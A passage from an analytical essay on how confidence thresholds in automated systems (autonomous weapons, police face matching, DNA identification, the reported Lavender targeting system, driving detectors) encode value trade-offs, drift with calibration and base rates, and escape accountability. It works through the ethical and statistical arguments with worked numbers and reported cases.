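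Cherifi's paper, an unreviewed proposal from a consultancy, reports that the agents resolved 78 per cent of incidents without human help, but only in controlled tests. The design still shows that a ban, unlike a threshold, can account for how bad a failure could be without anyone having to put a number on it. A confidence score estimates whether a repair will work, so 0.95 means the same chance of failure for a billing fault as for an emergency stop.

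A military version might forbid an autonomous weapon to fire on any building marked as a hospital. Enough evidence can satisfy Haque's certainty floor, but this ban would hold even if the evidence made it almost certain that fighters were using the building. Someone still has to decide what goes on the list by judging which mistakes are bad enough to justify a ban.

Incommensurability alone doesn't justify a ban. A ban ranks avoiding the harm above any amount of military gain, but the planner could not rank the two. Raz offers a better argument for refusing some trades. He imagines someone offered a large sum to leave their spouse for a month. Raz does not think that companionship is worth more than money, but he thinks that people who would put a price on it are not capable of that kind of relationship. A force might similarly refuse to let a machine weigh patients against military gain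 because it regards that refusal as part of respecting the patients. This argument is strongest for a short list of actions, because a force that applied it to every uncertain identification could never attack.

For the remaining cases, the force could pick a number by a fair procedure, such as taking the median of a panel's answers. If five members propose ratios of 10, 15, 30, 60 and 100, the median is 30 and the threshold is 0.968. The median has the advantage of giving the same result whether members state ratios or thresholds. Averaging the ratios gives 43, and so a threshold of 0.977, but averaging the five thresholds gives 0.958, which corresponds to a ratio of about 23.

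A fair procedure does not show how much a civilian's life is worth. Chang holds that how two things compare remains an open question even after someone settles the choice by an arbitrary stipulation. The panel's number is therefore a poor answer to a bereaved family who ask why the force accepted that risk. Committing to the number can still give the force a reason to act consistently. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Chang's view is that a person who commits to one of two options on a par creates a new reason to choose it again when the same choice comes up.

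The most workable of these approaches seems to be a short list of banned actions combined with a threshold chosen by a fair procedure. The agent would refer a case to a person when that person can learn something the agent cannot.

### Whether a threshold reveals values

If people can choose a threshold that their values don't determine, their choice may be weak evidence of those values. An engineer may have kept the software's default. A headquarters that can review only 200 identifications a day may set whatever threshold produces about 200, and lower it when more staff arrive, even though nobody's view of civilian deaths has changed. An officer who expects punishment for a mistaken attack but not for a missed target may demand 99 per cent certainty to protect his career.

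A threshold set by Cherifi's method may reveal little about the values behind it. The method picks the lowest threshold that keeps the share of failed actions within a chosen limit, so nobody has to compare the two errors, as with a cap on false positives. Suppose the limit is 5 per cent and the agents' calibrated scores are all either 0.99 or 0.80.

| Proposed repairs | Failures if the agents attempt them all | Lowest score allowed | Implied cost ratio |
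|---|---|---|---|
| 900 scored 0.99 and 100 scored 0.80 | 29 in 1,000 (2.9%) | 0.80 | 4 to 1 |
| 100 scored 0.99 and 100 scored 0.80 | 21 in 200 (10.5%) | 0.99 | 99 to 1 |

The operator has the same limit in both rows, and presumably the same values. The implied ratio changes because easy repairs make up more of the work in the first row and keep the overall failure rate low.

People can also choose the same threshold for different reasons. Of three officers who all choose 0.9, one may think a wrongful attack is nine times as bad as a miss, another may be copying an allied force, and the third may be worried about an inquiry. An outsider could tell them apart only by watching what they do when circumstances change. If their own force stopped holding inquiries, for example, only the third officer would have a reason to lower the threshold.

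These objections defeat the claim that a threshold shows what its setter believes, but they don't change what the agent does. If its scores are calibrated and it acts only above 0.9, then among cases just below the threshold it still misses about nine real ones for each false alarm it avoids. This affects the people it observes in the same way whether someone chose the threshold carefully or left it at a default.

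A threshold is better evidence of its setter's values when the setter knows what trade-off it implies and could easily change it. An engineer who never looked at the default threshold has made no judgement about civilian lives. If someone shows her that, at the margin, it allows one mistaken attack for every extra target gained, and she keeps it even though the only drawback of raising it would be losing some of those targets, she has accepted that trade. An understaffed headquarters that keeps the same threshold has not accepted the trade in the same way, because it may have no better option.

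### Using one ratio for the same people

Even if many ratios are defensible, using two of them at once can kill people needlessly. Suppose a force operates an armed drone and a remote-controlled gun in the same town, where both put the same civilians at risk. The drone's threshold is 0.9 and the gun's is 0.99, which imply ratios of 9 to 1 and 99 to 1. Both would be defensible if the range of defensible ratios were only slightly wider than 10 to 100.

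If the force raises the drone's threshold slightly, it loses nine targets for each mistaken attack it avoids. If it lowers the gun's threshold slightly, it gains 99 targets for each mistaken attack it adds. Over a large number of objects, the drone could therefore hit 99 fewer targets and make 11 fewer mistaken attacks, while the gun hit 99 more targets and made one more mistaken attack. The force would hit as many targets as before and make ten fewer mistaken attacks.

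The saving shrinks as the two ratios get closer and disappears when they are equal. The table gives the average results if the drone and the gun each have a sensor with a d′ of 3 and each observe 10,000 different objects, including 1,000 targets.

| Policy | Targets found | Missed targets | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone at 9 to 1 | 514 | 486 | 13.6 |
| Gun at 99 to 1 | 222 | 778 | 0.8 |
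| Total with two ratios | 736 | 1,264 | 14.4 |
| Total with both at about 27.5 to 1 | 736 | 1,264 | 7.6 |

Using one ratio cuts the number of mistaken attacks almost in half without missing more targets. This is better even if civilian life and military advantage have no common measure, because the military result is the same and fewer civilians come under attack. The calculation shows that the force could do better than its present combination, but not that 27.5 is the right ratio.

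Broome makes a related point about someone choosing between two incommensurable careers. She can make a series of switches, each permissible on its own, and end up in a worse version of the career she started with. Broome thinks this is not irrational if she changes her mind and repudiates her earlier choice, but he is puzzled by a person who endorses both choices "at one single time". A change of mind explains why a force raises its threshold from 0.9 to 0.99 after a review, but not why it would use both thresholds in the same town on the same day.

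Two different ratios can be consistent if the targets differ in value. Suppose the drone hunts rocket launchers, the gun fires on sentries, and missing a launcher is 11 times as bad as missing a sentry. Ratios of 9 to 1 for the drone and 99 to 1 for the gun then imply the same value for a civilian's life, because 9 launchers matter as much as 99 sentries. Setting both ratios to 27.5 to 1 would leave the total number of missed targets unchanged, but the force would miss more launchers and fewer sentries.

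The argument is also weaker if the drone and the gun operate in different towns. Moving both to a single ratio would still reduce the total number of mistaken attacks, but the average in the gun's town would rise from 0.8 to 3.8. The people there could reasonably ask why they should bear more risk to make another town safer.

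## Who sets the threshold

Several people and organisations, most of whom never see the target, can affect how certain an identification must be before anyone fires. A force can therefore end up with two different thresholds in the same town. For example, a drone might use its manufacturer's default while a gun uses a threshold chosen by a cautious battalion commander, and the manufacturer and the commander may not know about each other's choices.

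### From the treaty to the trigger

States set the outer limits through treaties and their military manuals, and their rules of engagement can demand more certainty than the law does.

Under mission command, an approach that many Western forces say they follow, commanders explain what they want to achieve and "set the risk threshold", and their subordinates decide how to act within it (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, *Meaningful Human Command*, 2026). Headquarters can also set technical standards before anyone has found a target. NATO's standards, as Sari describes them, specify how accurate and timely a detection must be, including how far off the reported location may be and how small an object may be.

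In principle, each level can add caution but not remove it. If a country's manual requires a probability above 0.5, its rules of engagement 0.8 and the commander 0.9, a soldier needs 0.9 to attack. Software can lower this threshold without anyone in the chain of command choosing to. In the earlier example, only 70 of every 100 objects that scored about 0.92 were T-72s. An operator who enters 0.92 to carry out the commander's order will therefore attack at a probability of 0.70, which is below even the 0.8 required by the rules of engagement.

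Scores from different vendors are not interchangeable either. Computer Weekly reported in 2023 that, in tests of NEC's face-matching program, a threshold of 0.6 gave about one false match per 6,000 people with a watchlist of 10,000 faces. The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) tested a Cognitec program and found that a threshold of 0.7 gave a false match in about a third of searches for people who were not in a database of 180,000 images. The tests used different databases, but a police force that changed vendors and kept its old threshold could still change its policy unintentionally.

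The law places the duty to verify a target on "those who plan or decide upon an attack". When states negotiated the treaty, Switzerland and Austria argued that only senior commanders could realistically carry out the precautions. The British manual now extends responsibility from commanders-in-chief down to individual soldiers who open fire on their own initiative. Responsibility depends on whether the person has any discretion over how to carry out the attack.

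An engineer who chooses a default setting may affect more attacks than any of these soldiers, but she does not plan or decide on any particular attack. The duty therefore falls on the commander who accepts her setting. He can fulfil it properly only if someone has told him how often identifications at that setting are correct.

### What people settle before launch

Before an autonomous weapon is launched, someone has to decide how good a match must be. Sari compares two arrangements modelled on Israeli weapons, the Harpy and the SPICE-250. He uses them as simplified types and does not claim to describe how any force operates the real weapons.

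The Harpy circles over an area and searches for radar signals, so the operator does not need to know where any radar is. It compares each signal it detects with a library of known hostile air-defence radars and dives on the source if it finds a match. If the radar switches off first, the weapon abandons the attack.

The SPICE-250 is a guided munition that recognises targets with a camera and a trained program. In normal use, the operator assigns each munition a specific target. According to its manufacturer, Rafael, the user's policy and rules of engagement determine whether it may attack something else if it cannot find that target. Sari imagines giving such a weapon more freedom, so that it would search an area for mobile air-defence systems and self-propelled artillery, rank the ones it found and divide its attacks among them.

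| Part of target verification | Harpy type | SPICE-250 type |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding which kinds of object are lawful targets | People, before launch | People, before launch |
| Setting the certainty a match must reach | People, before launch | People, before launch |
| Gathering information about each object | Mostly the weapon, from radar signals | Mostly the weapon, from camera images |
| Judging how reliable the information is | The weapon, using its signal library | The weapon, using features it has learned |
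| Confirming the particular object | The weapon, just before it strikes | The weapon, which also tracks the object until it strikes |

People set the threshold for both weapons, but the same number gives them less control over the SPICE-250 type. The Harpy searches for hostile radar signals, the feature that defines its targets. The SPICE-250 type relies on visual features that are only proxies for what makes a target lawful, so a decoy with the right outline might pass. Sari also notes that the manufacturer describes the munition as learning the characteristics of its targets. If a weapon could adjust its own target profiles or thresholds as it learned, the person who approved 0.95 before launch would no longer know what certainty it required.

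This threshold also covers only the target's identity. The weapon's users still have to judge whether the expected harm to bystanders is excessive, which Sari argues they cannot fully do until the weapon has picked a specific target. They can have the weapon send information back to a person, which slows the attack, or let it make the judgement itself, which he thinks is beyond present AI. They can also program it to break off when it detects a risk to civilians. That requires a second threshold, for how likely it must be that civilians are present before the weapon breaks off. A threshold of 1 per cent might stop it from ever attacking in a town, while one of 50 per cent would let it attack even if civilians were almost as likely to be there as not.

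### Whether a machine may judge a target

The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) takes a stricter position. It accepts that machines can perform technical tasks, but holds that people must decide whether an attack is lawful and cannot delegate that decision to "machine processes". This includes deciding whether an object is a military objective. The ICRC argues that the legal definitions depend on context and values and cannot be wholly reduced to a quantitative formula.

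Because an autonomous weapon picks its targets after activation, the ICRC concludes that the commander must make all the legal judgements beforehand and ensure that every strike the weapon might make would be lawful, wherever and whenever it is active. That is realistic only under tight limits, so the ICRC wants states to restrict the types of target, the area and the duration, and to keep such weapons away from civilians. It also wants a ban on autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain, and on those that target people. The ICRC (2026) warns in an August working paper that weapons aimed at people also endanger fighters who are wounded, sick or surrendering.

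Sari objects that the line between technical and legal tasks is unclear, because a weapon that checks whether a signal matches its library with a required level of confidence is already doing part of what the law means by verifying a target. He also argues that the duty to verify applies to the specific object, which the commander cannot classify at activation because the weapon has not found it yet. If a person had to make every legal judgement before activation, no autonomous weapon could comply with the law. The ICRC does not claim that none could, so Sari thinks it should give up the absolute rule.

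In his view, a weapon that holds fire below a set level of confidence applies the rule of doubt. Whether that level is high enough is a question about the weapon's programming, and the same question would arise if a soldier applied it. But he thinks that if people could feasibly verify a target with more confidence than the machine, the duty to do everything feasible requires commanders to involve them, other things being equal. If waiting for them would destroy the military advantage, the law may allow the machine to do the whole task, provided it can verify targets well enough and the benefit outweighs the likely humanitarian harm.

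Sari's argument is strong against a literal ban on delegating legal judgements, but it leaves much of the ICRC's practical case intact. A commander who sends the weapon to a stretch of sea where almost every object is an enemy warship has already made most of the judgement. Little depends on the weapon's threshold there, whereas almost everything depends on it in a town where targets are rare.

States have not settled the issue. The UN group of experts negotiating on these weapons circulated a draft in June 2026 that calls for "assessment of legal obligations by a human". Sari thinks this could mean either that a person must be accountable for the assessment or must make it. Even the second reading leaves open who should choose the required certainty and how high it should be.

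### Whether the expert can leave the choice to others

The developer could supply a probability and the commander could supply the values. Philosophers have argued since the 1950s about whether the work can be divided this way.

In his 1953 paper, *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, Rudner argued that making value judgements is part of scientists' work as scientists. No amount of evidence makes a hypothesis certain, so scientists who accept or reject one have to decide when the evidence is strong enough, and that depends on how serious a mistake would be.

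Richard Jeffrey replied in 1956, in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, that scientists need not accept or reject hypotheses. They can report how probable a hypothesis is and let other people decide what to do. His example was the hypothesis that a batch of polio vaccine contains no live virus. A doctor who wants to give the vaccine to children needs more certainty than a vet who wants to give it to animals. Reporting a probability lets each apply their own threshold, whereas declaring the batch safe or unsafe imposes the wrong threshold on one of them.

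A developer whose software reports only "target" or "not a target" has chosen the threshold for every customer. This is a good argument against building one threshold into software that many people will use. Elkan similarly advises estimating probabilities before applying a threshold.

Rudner had anticipated the reply, arguing that a scientist who reports a probability of 0.8 has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 0.8, and so has judged the evidence for that hypothesis good enough. Jeffrey answered that having a degree of belief is different from accepting a claim about that degree. Jeffrey may be right about a person's beliefs, but a recognition system's probability comes from a long process in which people have to make definite choices.

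The instructions given to the people who label the images can change the trade-off a threshold makes. Suppose a program gives 100 vehicles a score of 0.9. Seventy are clearly T-72s, ten are clearly something else, and the labellers can't identify the other 20. If they are told to label doubtful vehicles as T-72s, the records will show 90 T-72s, and the program will seem perfectly calibrated at that score however often it is checked against those labels. If only half of the doubtful vehicles are T-72s, the true figure is 80. A commander who sets the threshold at 0.9 because he thinks a false positive is nine times as bad as a miss will in effect be acting as if it were only four times as bad.

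Training weights can have a larger effect, but they are easier to correct. Developers often weight errors on rare objects more heavily during training. If each target counts nine times as much as any other object, the program learns to overstate the odds of a target ninefold, and reports an even chance as 90 per cent. Anyone who knows the weight can correct this by dividing the reported odds by nine. A customer who doesn't know it may set a threshold of 90 per cent and attack when there is only an even chance that the object is a target.

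Developers' choice of calibration data can also expose the commander to a risk he never approved. If they leave out blurred images because these are hard to label, the program may be well calibrated on clear images but overconfident on blurred ones.

A defender of Jeffrey could answer that the people labelling the images should also report probabilities. If they marked each doubtful vehicle as 50 per cent likely to be a T-72, the program would learn the right figure of 80 per cent. This would solve the problem in the example, but someone would still have to decide how carefully to check those estimates and when to stop, and it is reasonable to check longer when mistakes would be worse. The philosopher Heather Douglas made a similar point in 2000 about experiments that exposed rats to dioxin. Pathologists disagreed about which liver slides showed tumours, and whoever classified the borderline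 slides was favouring one kind of error before anyone calculated a risk.

Jeffrey's division of labour is therefore worth attempting, although a probability always reflects some of its maker's judgements. The division works best when the developer publishes the labelling rules, weights and calibration data, so that whoever sets the threshold can correct for those judgements.

### Identifying the dead at the World Trade Center

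After the attacks of 11 September 2001, a panel of experts advised on using DNA to identify human remains from the World Trade Center. A false positive would give a family the wrong person's remains. After a false negative, the remains would stay unidentified, but a laboratory could try again later. New York's medical examiner was still making new identifications more than 20 years after the attacks.

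The identification effort required a 99.9 per cent probability that an identification was correct. According to Carmody's *Statistical Threshold*, the panel agreed to be conservative in all its calculations "to guard against false identifications". By the usual formula, this threshold implies that a false identification is 999 times as bad as a missed one. The figure is easier to defend because a missed identification often meant only a delay.

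The strength of the DNA evidence this requires depends on how many people the remains might belong to. If 5,000 people were missing and the remains were equally likely to come from any of them, the odds against a particular person were 4,999 to 1 before the DNA test. To reach odds of 999 to 1 in favour, the test had to produce a likelihood ratio of 999 × 4,999, or about 5 million. If other evidence had already narrowed the list to 50 people, a ratio of about 49,000 would have been enough.

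The laboratory aimed much higher. It wanted no more than a one-in-a-million chance that any of the 5,000 people would match by accident. If L is the likelihood ratio, and 1/L is the chance that an unrelated person matches, the condition is

1 − (1 − 1/L)^5,000 ≤ 1/1,000,000.

This gives an L of about 5 billion, but Carmody puts the requirement at 10 billion. With 5,000 equally likely people, a likelihood ratio of 10 billion leaves about one chance in 2 million that the identification is wrong. Among 10,000 identifications that only just reached 99.9 per cent, about ten would be wrong, whereas at the laboratory's target there would probably be none.

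This case comes close to Jeffrey's ideal. The laboratory could report the strength of the DNA evidence, the number of missing people gave a starting probability, and the threshold was a separate choice. But all the calculations were conservative, so caution also entered the probabilities. If cautious assumptions about the victims' ancestry halved a likelihood ratio, an identification whose probability should have been 99.95 per cent would have come out at 99.9 per cent. The true ratio implied by the threshold would then be about 2,000 to 1.

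### Face matching by British police

British police can compare a picture of an unknown suspect with about 19 million photographs on the Police National Database, most of them taken in custody. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) reports about 25,000 searches a month. Officers treat the results as leads, and both a trained user and an investigator must compare the faces before anyone acts.

In September 2024, police chiefs learned from tests by the National Physical Laboratory that the facial recognition program was more likely to suggest wrong matches for women, Black people and people aged 40 or under. *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, a December 2025 investigation by Wilding and Boffey for Liberty Investigates and the Guardian, reports that the National Police Chiefs' Council then ordered a higher threshold, which greatly reduced the bias. The council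 reversed the decision the following month, after police forces complained that they were getting fewer leads.

The council's documents, which the journalists saw, show that the higher threshold reduced the share of searches that returned a possible match from 56 to 14 per cent. At 25,000 searches a month, the number with a possible match would fall from 14,000 to 3,500. The Home Office's public summary confirms the bias but doesn't mention that anyone raised or lowered the threshold.

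The laboratory's published results show what was at stake, although it used a database about one-hundredth the size.

| Threshold | Right person found, if in the database | False match, all searches for people not in the database | False match, Black women | False match, white women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 71.6% | 14.9% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 38.5% | 3.2% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 9.9% | 0.1% |
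| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 1.2% | 0.0% |
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Suppose police make 1,000 searches for people in the database and 1,000 for people who are not. Raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.85 loses 16 correct matches and avoids 25 false ones. Raising it again to 0.90 loses another 55 correct matches and avoids only about two more false ones.

The same change affects some groups very differently from others. If all 2,000 pictures show Black women, raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.85 loses 14 correct matches and avoids 87 false ones. Keeping the lower threshold then makes sense only if missing a match is at least six times as bad as a false match. If the pictures all show white women, the change loses 18 correct matches and avoids about one false one, so the lower threshold is better even if a false match is several times as bad as a miss. A single threshold therefore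 implies a different judgment for each group about how bad a miss is relative to a false match, even if whoever chose it values the two groups equally.

A higher threshold reduces false matches for everyone, but the laboratory found that it can increase the relative imbalance between groups. At 0.70, searches for Black women were about five times as likely as searches for white women to give a false match. At 0.80, they were almost 100 times as likely, but the difference between the two rates had fallen from 57 percentage points to 10. Which threshold counts as less biased depends on whether people care more about the ratio or about the number of innocent people affected.

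The fall from 56 to 14 per cent doesn't show how many useful leads police lost. If 21 of the 42 results lost in every 100 searches included the right person, police accepted one useless result for each real lead when they restored the lower threshold. If only four did, they accepted more than nine. In the laboratory's test, the software found 91.9 per cent of the people in the database even at a threshold of 0.90, which suggests that many of the lost results were false. But police often work from poor CCTV images, which can lower the scores of real matches too.

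The best argument for a lower threshold is that officers check each match, so a false match they reject mostly just takes up their time. The council's documents recorded no reports of wrongful arrests from these searches by November 2025. But nobody knows how many people police have questioned because of a false match, and because the program picks out similar faces, its mistakes are the hardest kind for officers to spot.

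The Home Office and the police chiefs refused to tell the journalists what threshold was in use in December 2025. The official summary doesn't state it either, but reports that at the police setting the program finds the right person in over 99 per cent of searches if that person is in the database. If this figure comes from the published test, the threshold was about 0.80 or lower. At those thresholds, at least 2.7 per cent of searches for people outside the test database gave a false match.

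The Home Office planned to test a replacement in early 2026. A second Home Office *Summary* (2025) covers Idemia's program, which the department intends to use in a new national service. The department says its new algorithm can run at settings with no significant difference between groups, but someone will still have to choose those settings and keep to them if forces complain again.

### Lavender

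The most serious of these cases rests largely on anonymous testimony. In April 2024, the journalist Yuval Abraham published an investigation in +972 Magazine and Local Call based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. They described a system called Lavender that rated almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 by how likely they were to be a militant. Early in the war that began in October 2023, it reportedly marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants.

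According to the officers, the army approved the system for wide use after checking a sample of several hundred people it had marked and finding that about 90 per cent were affiliated with Hamas or Islamic Jihad. They said staff often spent only about 20 seconds on each person before authorising a bombing, mainly to check that the target was male.

The Israeli military denied using an AI system that identifies militants or predicts whether someone is a militant. It described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people whom forces may attack. It also said analysts must independently verify that each target meets the legal requirements. Outsiders cannot check either account without access to the system and the records of strikes.

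If the sample was typical, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people were not militants. The 10 per cent error rate is an average, and people just above the cut-off are more likely than the others to have been misidentified. If officers lowered the cut-off and added 5,000 people, 60 per cent of them militants, the accuracy of the whole list would fall only from 90 to about 86 per cent, but two of every five people added would be misidentified. Adding them implies a judgement that wrongly marking someone is at most 1.5 times as bad as missing a militant.

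The officers said the cut-off did change. One recalled that they were under constant pressure to find more targets, and that on days without enough at the usual rating, they attacked targets with a lower one. If that is accurate, the demand for targets helped to set the threshold, much as staff numbers did at the understaffed headquarters described earlier.

The labels may have mattered as much as the cut-off. Someone who had worked with the team that trained Lavender told Abraham that the training data included civil defence workers under a loose definition of "Hamas operative". A system trained this way can give a rescue worker a high rating, and a check that used the same definition would count that rating as correct. The reported 90 per cent also measured affiliation with an armed group, which is not always enough to make someone a lawful target.

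### Who could object

| Case | Who chose the threshold | Main reason | Who could object |
|---|---|---|---|
| World Trade Center | The identification effort, with an expert panel | Avoiding false identifications | Families and other experts |
| Police face matching | National police chiefs | First less bias, then more leads | Police forces, within weeks; the public, a year later |
| Lavender, as the officers described it | Army intelligence and commanders | More targets | People inside the army |

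At the World Trade Center, every family risked both errors, receiving the wrong remains or receiving none, so the panel had little reason to favour one group over another. Carmody's account also gives the formula and the numbers behind it, so an outsider can tell that 10 billion is twice what the formula requires.

In police face matching, missed matches and false matches affected different people. Police forces noticed at once when a higher threshold lost them leads, and they could complain to the body that had raised it. The people most at risk from a false match were those whose photographs were in the database, including some who had never been convicted. They would not normally learn that they had appeared in a search, so they had no reason to complain when the threshold fell.

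The Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection law, could have spoken for them, but the police and the Home Office had not told it about the bias. It learned of the bias only about a week before publishing its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025). Its deputy commissioner called this disappointing, given the office's regular contact with the Home Office and police. The Association of Police and Crime Commissioners, which represents the elected officials who oversee police forces, also criticised how the police had deployed the technology. The Home Office has since asked the police inspectorate to investigate and expected it to start by the end of March 2026.

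People an army marks as militants have even less chance to object, because warning them would defeat the purpose of an attack. Any challenge has to come from inside the army before the attack or from an investigation after it. The Israeli Supreme Court's 2006 judgment on targeted killings required the army to have thoroughly verified information about the identity and activity of any civilian it says is taking part in hostilities. It also required an independent investigation after each attack on such a person. To judge whether the threshold was defensible, investigators would need to know the person's rating, the cut-off in force that day and who had last changed it.

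## Why a fixed threshold leaves behaviour uncertain

A threshold determines what an agent does with a score. How often the agent acts, and how often it is wrong, also depends on what the score means in the current conditions, how common targets are, how many times the agent looks, and what people do with its verdicts. All of these can change while the threshold stays at, say, 0.9. Even investigators who knew the threshold an army used on a given day could not tell from it how many of the people the army attacked were not militants.

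### When a score of 0.9 does not mean 90 per cent

Many image classifiers produce their scores with softmax, which exponentiates the network's raw outputs and divides each result by the sum of the results. The scores lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1, but they need not match how often the network is right, as *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts with an application to concept drift* points out.

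Researchers usually measure the mismatch as expected calibration error. They group identifications by score, find the gap between the average score and the share that were right in each group, and average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight. An error of 0.20 means scores and accuracy differ by 20 percentage points on average. The earlier T-72 example had a gap of 22 points, with a score of 0.92 when the actual chance was 70 per cent.

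In *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026) trained five detectors on clear daytime driving scenes, then tested them in fog, rain, snow and darkness without retraining. *Have I Seen Enough?* (2026) describes a probe, a small program that uses a video-language model's internal state to estimate whether the model has processed enough of a video to answer a question. The table gives the calibration errors from both papers.

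| Program | Familiar conditions | Changed conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Three YOLO detectors | 0.02 | 0.01 to 0.02 |
| Faster R-CNN detector | 0.20 | 0.24 to 0.28 |
| DETR detector | 0.44 | 0.53 to 0.58 |
| Probe on video-language models | 0.10 to 0.14 | 0.81 |

A threshold can transfer badly to new data. With the threshold from the original data, the probe was right 14 per cent of the time on the new test, compared with 87 per cent with a threshold chosen for that test.

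Models can remain reasonably well calibrated in new conditions. Vision-language classifiers, which match pictures to written labels, had fairly small calibration errors even without extra training. *Towards Calibrating Prompt Tuning of Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports an average error of 0.044 on ten ordinary image sets, with individual sets ranging from 0.016 to 0.091. *M-PFT* (2026) reports 0.039 on four harder variants of the large image collection ImageNet, including one made up of sketches.

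The confidence that models state in words can be much less accurate. In *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence* (2026), two vision-language models had errors of 0.43 and 0.40. A training method called *VL-Calibration* (2026) reduced these to 0.12 and 0.08, but the stated confidence still depended little on the model's description of the picture. Such a model's average confidence can be close to its accuracy even when its confidence gives little indication of which pictures it has misread.

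The wording of a request can also affect whether an agent acts. Some detectors search for whatever the user describes in a short phrase. *Does Your VFM Speak Plant?* (2026), which tests such detectors on flowers, notes that the same object may score 0.78 with one phrase and 0.15 with another. With a threshold of 0.5, the agent would act only when given the first phrase.

The low calibration errors for the YOLO detectors may be misleading, because detectors propose many objects with scores close to zero, which *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) names as a drawback of the measure. Suppose a detector makes 10,000 proposals. It scores 9,800 of them at 0.01, of which 1 per cent are real, and the other 200 at 0.9, of which only half are real. The calibration error is 0.008, which looks excellent, but an agent that acts on scores of 0.9 or above would be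 wrong half the time.

Good calibration can also hide a large fall in the share of objects a detector finds. YOLO11m, one of Mahin and colleagues' detectors, was better calibrated at night than in clear daylight, with a calibration error of 0.014 against 0.021. But it found only 36 per cent of the people in the night scenes, compared with 55 per cent by day. The night scenes came from a different set of recordings, so darkness may not explain the whole difference.

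Fog can also make a program underconfident. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (Taylor, Picón and Dhakal, 2026) describes a program that estimates the probability that each detection is a real object. The user sets how many false alarms they would accept to avoid one miss. If the user chooses ten, the program keeps any detection with a probability of at least 1/11, or 9.1 per cent. On a large set of ordinary driving images, the program's average calibration error was only about a tenth of a percentage point. But in fog, 17 per cent of the detections near the 9.1 per cent threshold were real. The program was therefore rejecting detections that would have added only about five false alarms for each real object, although the user had accepted ten.

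### When targets become rarer

In the earlier example with 1,000 objects, 50 of them targets, a threshold of 0.9 meant acting on readings above 2.57. Suppose non-targets replace 45 of the targets, leaving only 5, while the sensor and the 2.57 cutoff stay the same.

A reading of 2.57 still has a likelihood ratio of 171, but the odds against a target have risen from 19:1 to 199:1. The odds of a target after that reading therefore fall from 171/19, or 9, to 171/199, or about 0.86, which is a probability of about 0.46. A force that keeps this threshold now acts as if attacking something else were 0.86 times as bad as missing a target, rather than 9 times as bad.

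| Targets per 1,000 objects | Chance of a target at the cutoff | Implied cost ratio | Mistaken attacks | Share of attacks that are mistaken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 99.4% | 171 to 1 | 0.09 | 0.3% |
| 50 | 90% | 9 to 1 | 0.17 | 5.5% |
| 5 | 46% | 0.86 to 1 | 0.18 | 38% |

The number of mistaken attacks hardly changes between the last two rows, while the number of targets the force finds falls from 2.9 to 0.29. A local resident who is not a target faces about the same danger from the agent in both rows, but the military reason for accepting that danger is much weaker in the last one.

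If a false positive is still nine times as bad as a miss, the agent now does more harm than one that never acts. It misses 4.7 of the 5 targets and makes 0.18 mistaken attacks, for a total loss of 6.3, compared with 5 for never acting. With this sensor and so few targets, restoring the threshold of 0.9 means raising the cutoff to 3.75, where the agent would find about one target in 330 and be almost useless.

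The agent would still display 0.90 for a reading of 2.57, with no sign of the problem. A force can cause the change itself, because the more targets it destroys, the fewer remain among the things that resemble them.

### Looking again and again

A camera that takes 30 frames a second looks at a parked lorry 1,000 times in about half a minute. Suppose there is a 0.1 per cent chance on each look that the program will take the lorry for a target. If the looks are independent, so that an error on one makes an error on the next no more or less likely, the chance of at least one false positive is

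1 − 0.999^1,000 = 0.63.

An agent that fires at the first positive result would probably destroy the lorry, even though each look is 99.9 per cent reliable.

Successive looks are rarely independent. If a pipe on the lorry resembles a gun barrel from one angle, it will probably still resemble one a thirtieth of a second later. The table shows what happens if looks come in runs in which every look gives the same result.

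| Looks that share the same result | Chance of at least one false positive in 1,000 looks |
|---|---|
| None (independent) | 63% |
| Runs of 10 | 9.5% |
| Runs of 100 | 1.0% |
| All 1,000 | 0.1% |

In every row, the average is one false positive per lorry. In the last row, one lorry out of 1,000 causes 1,000 false positives and the other 999 cause none. The error rate per look is therefore not enough to predict how many lorries the agent will attack.

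Correlation has the opposite effect on an agent that asks for confirmation. If it needs two positive results before it fires, independent errors reduce the chance of a mistake from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in a million. If both looks always share the same error, the chance stays at 1 in 1,000, and the second look adds only false confidence. US forces looked at the white Toyota in Kabul many times, but those looks shared the same error.

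Extra readings can be very valuable when their errors are independent. With ten independent readings of each of the original 1,000 objects, an agent that attacked whenever any reading exceeded 2.57 would find about 22 targets instead of 2.9 and make 1.7 mistaken attacks instead of 0.17. An agent that averaged the ten readings would do far better, because its d′ would rise from 2 to 2√10, or about 6.3, and it would hardly ever make a mistake. Moving the camera or adding a sensor that measures something else is more likely to make errors nearly independent than taking more frames from the same place.

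### When the label keeps changing

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that the car's driving program detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact but never identified her as a pedestrian.

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None, not in the car's way |
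| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

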